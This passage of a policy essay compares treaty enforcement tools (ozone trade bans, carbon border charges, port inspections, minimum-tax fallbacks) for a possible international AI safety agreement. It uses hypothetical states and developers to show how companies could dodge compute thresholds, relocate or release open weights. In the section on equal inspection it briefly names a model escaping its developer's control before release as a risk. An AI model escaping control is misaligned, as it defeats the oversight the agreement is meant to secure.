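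Josephson estimates that a rule based on training compute has only about a 20 percent chance of spreading this way from California. One reason is that a developer can save a copy of a model partway through training. Halden could sell Californians the copy it saved at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and keep training the original for customers elsewhere. He estimates about an 80 percent chance for a rule on models trained on Californians' personal data, since developers can't realistically separate that data from everyone else's. He gives the same chance to rules modelled on the EU's proposed AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk.

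These percentages are one author's judgement from before either law passed. Josephson also saw a lack of public will to regulate large models as a point against the compute rule, but California has since adopted such a rule. SB 53 also makes the saved copy less useful, because its duties depend on what a developer has trained, not on which version it sells. Still, Josephson's last condition helps predict which AI duties will spread. A developer that has tested a model for dangerous abilities has the results for every market, so one demanding government can improve safety elsewhere. Filters on a model's answers are less likely to spread because a developer can easily switch them off in a single country.

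Losing market access is a strong threat only while a developer's customers in the party states are worth more to it than the freedom to ignore the rule. If half of Halden's $8 billion in annual revenue comes from party states and a quarter of that is profit, leaving those markets would reduce its profit by $1 billion a year. It wouldn't leave to avoid a $20 million testing bill, but it might if the agreement banned a training run that it expected to earn far more than $1 billion a year.

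A developer can also withhold a single product. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models, under a licence that did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the versions that could interpret images. Meta said this was because European regulation was unpredictable. European users lost access to those versions, but Meta did not have to change how it had trained them. Market rules have even less effect on a model that its developer uses only internally.

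### Limits on trade with outsiders

Parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states that stayed out. They banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also stopped buying from non-parties listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. Customs officers enforced the bans at the border.

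These bans made threats against free riders more convincing, because a party that refused imports lost little by doing so and protected its own manufacturers from competitors who could still use cheap chemicals. The bans also became more powerful as membership grew, because each new party was another market that outsiders lost.

The protocol also required its parties to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible, since a circuit board looks the same whichever solvent cleaned it. AI would present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Norland could refuse to let Corvane sell its model, but it could hardly recognize every drug, design or piece of software produced in Estmark with the model's help.

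Chips are the closest equivalent to the chemicals themselves, because a developer needs them and only a few countries can make them. If Norland and Sarrow controlled the supply, they could refuse to sell to Estmark until it joined. The ban would work slowly because Corvane would keep the chips it already had, and it would give Estmark a strong reason to build its own factories.

The EU's carbon border charge lets trade continue but makes importers pay for the difference between the EU's carbon rules and those of the exporting country. It covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity, and is based on the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. When the charge applies in full, from 2034, the importer of a tonne of steel that took two tonnes of carbon dioxide to make would pay €140 at a carbon price of €70 a tonne. If the steelmaker had already paid €20 per tonne of carbon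 dioxide at home, the charge would fall to €100.

In 2025 the EU exempted importers of no more than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year, not counting hydrogen and electricity. According to the Commission, this spared about 90 percent of importers and left 99 percent of the emissions covered. The exemption works because a small importer of steel brings in little steel. But a company that downloads one copy of Corvane's model can share it with everyone in Norland, so an exemption for small importers of AI models could defeat the rule.

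Exporters can also lower their border charges without polluting less. A steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. Corvane could likewise offer a tested model in Norland while continuing to develop an untested one in Estmark. A border charge would also suit AI badly because nobody knows how much to charge for a skipped safety test.

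### The same inspection for every ship

Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, parties must apply its requirements to ships from non-party states that dock in their ports, as far as necessary to give these ships "no more favourable treatment". The main treaty on ship safety has a similar rule. A shipowner therefore gains little by registering a ship in a non-party state if the ship's customers are in countries that have joined.

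Port officials enforce these rules. They usually start with a ship's certificates and look further if something seems wrong. A ship from a non-party has no certificate under the treaty, so they examine the ship itself to see whether it meets an equivalent standard. They can detain it until the owner repairs the faults. After the *Amoco Cadiz* disaster, 14 European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which Canada and others later joined. Members share the results because an owner could otherwise send a bad ship to the least demanding port. They also inspect ships with bad records more often and can ban a ship from the whole region after repeated detentions.

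Under the same principle in an AI agreement, Corvane's model would have to pass the same tests as Halden's, run by the same evaluators, before any company in Norland could offer it. Norland would not need Estmark's permission or any power over Corvane's data centre. Cloud companies and app stores would serve as the port, since they can refuse to host a model that hasn't passed.

Port inspection protects the sea far from the port, because a tanker with a sound hull is less likely to spill oil anywhere. An AI inspection would do less for the rest of the world if Corvane could sell a safer version in Norland and a riskier one elsewhere. An inspection at the border also happens after training, too late to prevent someone from stealing the model, or the model from escaping its developer's control, before release.

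### A tax that other countries collect

The global minimum tax has a fallback for countries that don't collect it. Suppose Halden has a subsidiary in Estmark with $1 billion in profit, taxed at 5 percent. The agreed minimum is 15 percent, so $100 million is missing. Estmark can collect this money itself. If it doesn't, the country of Halden's ultimate parent can, and if that country doesn't either, the other participating countries where Halden operates divide the bill under the undertaxed profits rule. A country's share is

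½ × (its share of employees) + ½ × (its share of tangible assets)

counting only the countries that apply the rule. If Sarrow has 60 percent of those employees and 40 percent of the assets, it collects half, or $50 million. Estmark gains nothing by leaving the profit untaxed, because someone else will tax it. Several low-tax countries have introduced minimum taxes of their own for this reason.

The fallback was much less effective against the United States. The Trump administration objected to other countries taxing American companies' profits, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on countries that did so. The G7 governments agreed that June to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026 the wider group of countries behind the minimum tax agreed to let groups with an American ultimate parent avoid both the parent-country tax and the undertaxed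 profits rule. These groups still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned there. The arrangement relies on America's own taxes to serve a similar purpose, and the countries plan to review it by 2029.

An AI agreement could have a similar fallback. If Estmark failed to supervise Corvane, any party where Corvane had a subsidiary could demand the safety records and fine the subsidiary for refusing. This would put pressure on a company with offices in many countries, but very little on one that kept its staff and assets in Estmark. The American exemption suggests that smaller parties would also struggle to use such a rule against companies from a powerful state that objected. A fallback can help make Estmark comply, but the agreement would still need the United States as a founder.

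### Pipit moves and Corvane publishes its weights

Suppose the testing threshold is due to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in the agreement's fifth year. Pipit Labs trains with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and moves its parent company, staff and computing to Estmark in the fourth year, while it is still exempt. Meanwhile, Corvane releases the weights of its largest model for free.

| Tool | Pipit after its move | Corvane's open weights |
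|---|---|---|
| Ultimate-parent test | Escapes, unless the law continues to cover companies that have left | No effect |
| Market access | Has duties if it sells to customers in party states | Can punish Corvane if it does business there, but can't recall copies |
| Limits on chips | Can slow its next model | Can slow its next model, but not the one already released |
| Equal inspection | Has to pass the same tests before it sells in party states | Applies to companies that host the model, but hardly to private users |
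| Fallback enforcement | Works only if it keeps a subsidiary in a party state | Works only if it has a subsidiary in a party state |

Pipit's move is the easier case. When an American company puts a foreign parent above itself, American tax law can still treat that parent as American if the company's old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it and the group does little real business in its new country. Norland could similarly apply the next phase to any developer that left after the treaty was signed and still had mostly the same owners. To enforce this, Norland would need leverage over Pipit, for example through its customers, its investors or the data centre it rents from. The rule would not cover founders who started their company in Estmark.

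Norland could try to control Pipit's computing with something like the American chip rule. Pipit usually trains a model on 2,000 H100s, well above the American threshold, for about a month. With 757 chips, it would stay below the threshold and finish in about 11 weeks. A limit that stops a company from reaching the frontier may therefore only inconvenience a small developer whose models are dangerous for some other reason, as Pipit's biology model was.

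Corvane's release is harder to deal with because most of these tools rely on a sale. Corvane doesn't need paying customers in Norland, and the model doesn't have to pass through a port. Norland can prohibit local companies from hosting or using it, which would affect a hospital or a bank, but a criminal with a copy would ignore the prohibition. The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, in which case the full duties apply. But a fine imposed after the release wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

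To prevent the release, the parties have to act before or during training. The American chip rule may already affect real developers in Corvane's position, since Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models and some have trained models on chips rented abroad. Their next models may be delayed if they can't get licences. An agreement that included China could go further and require tests before the weights went online.

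### Trade law and fairness

Governments outside an agreement would probably challenge these tools as disguised protectionism. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from favouring one member's goods over another's, or their own goods over imports. The rules allow exceptions, for example to protect health or national security. Online access to an AI model is usually a service, which comes under a separate WTO agreement with similar exceptions. The WTO has not yet ruled on whether AI safety fits any of these exceptions.

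The most useful precedent is a trade dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles, and several Asian countries complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles abroad could justify a trade ban but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. American officials had negotiated seriously with countries in the western Atlantic and given them three years to adapt, while the Asian countries got four months. The United States then made its rules more flexible, offered to negotiate with the Asian countries, and won a second ruling in 2001.

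By that standard, requiring the same tests of Halden and Corvane would be the easiest tool to defend, especially if Estmark had received a real offer to join. The licence requirement for chips sent to five countries would be harder to defend as fair, because a Malaysian company needs a licence while an American-owned one next door needs only monthly reports from its supplier. The United States would presumably rely on the national security exception.

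A WTO ruling might have little practical effect. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing. Retaliation is the more immediate risk. Russia began a WTO case against the carbon border charge in 2025, and India and China have criticized the charge as unfair to developing countries.

States with young AI industries could make a similar complaint about an AI agreement. Norland and Sarrow would have built their lead before there were any limits, chosen the thresholds between themselves, and then shut Estmark out of their markets for declining to sign. The complaint is stronger against a ban on large training runs, which would preserve the founders' lead, than against a safety test that a company in Estmark could pass. The founders could partly answer the complaint by accepting safety tests carried out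 in Estmark.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that hadn't joined could still avoid the trade bans if it submitted data showing that it met the protocol's limits and the parties agreed that it did. Estmark could earn the same treatment for its AI companies without signing anything, but it would have to let inspectors check how those companies train their models.
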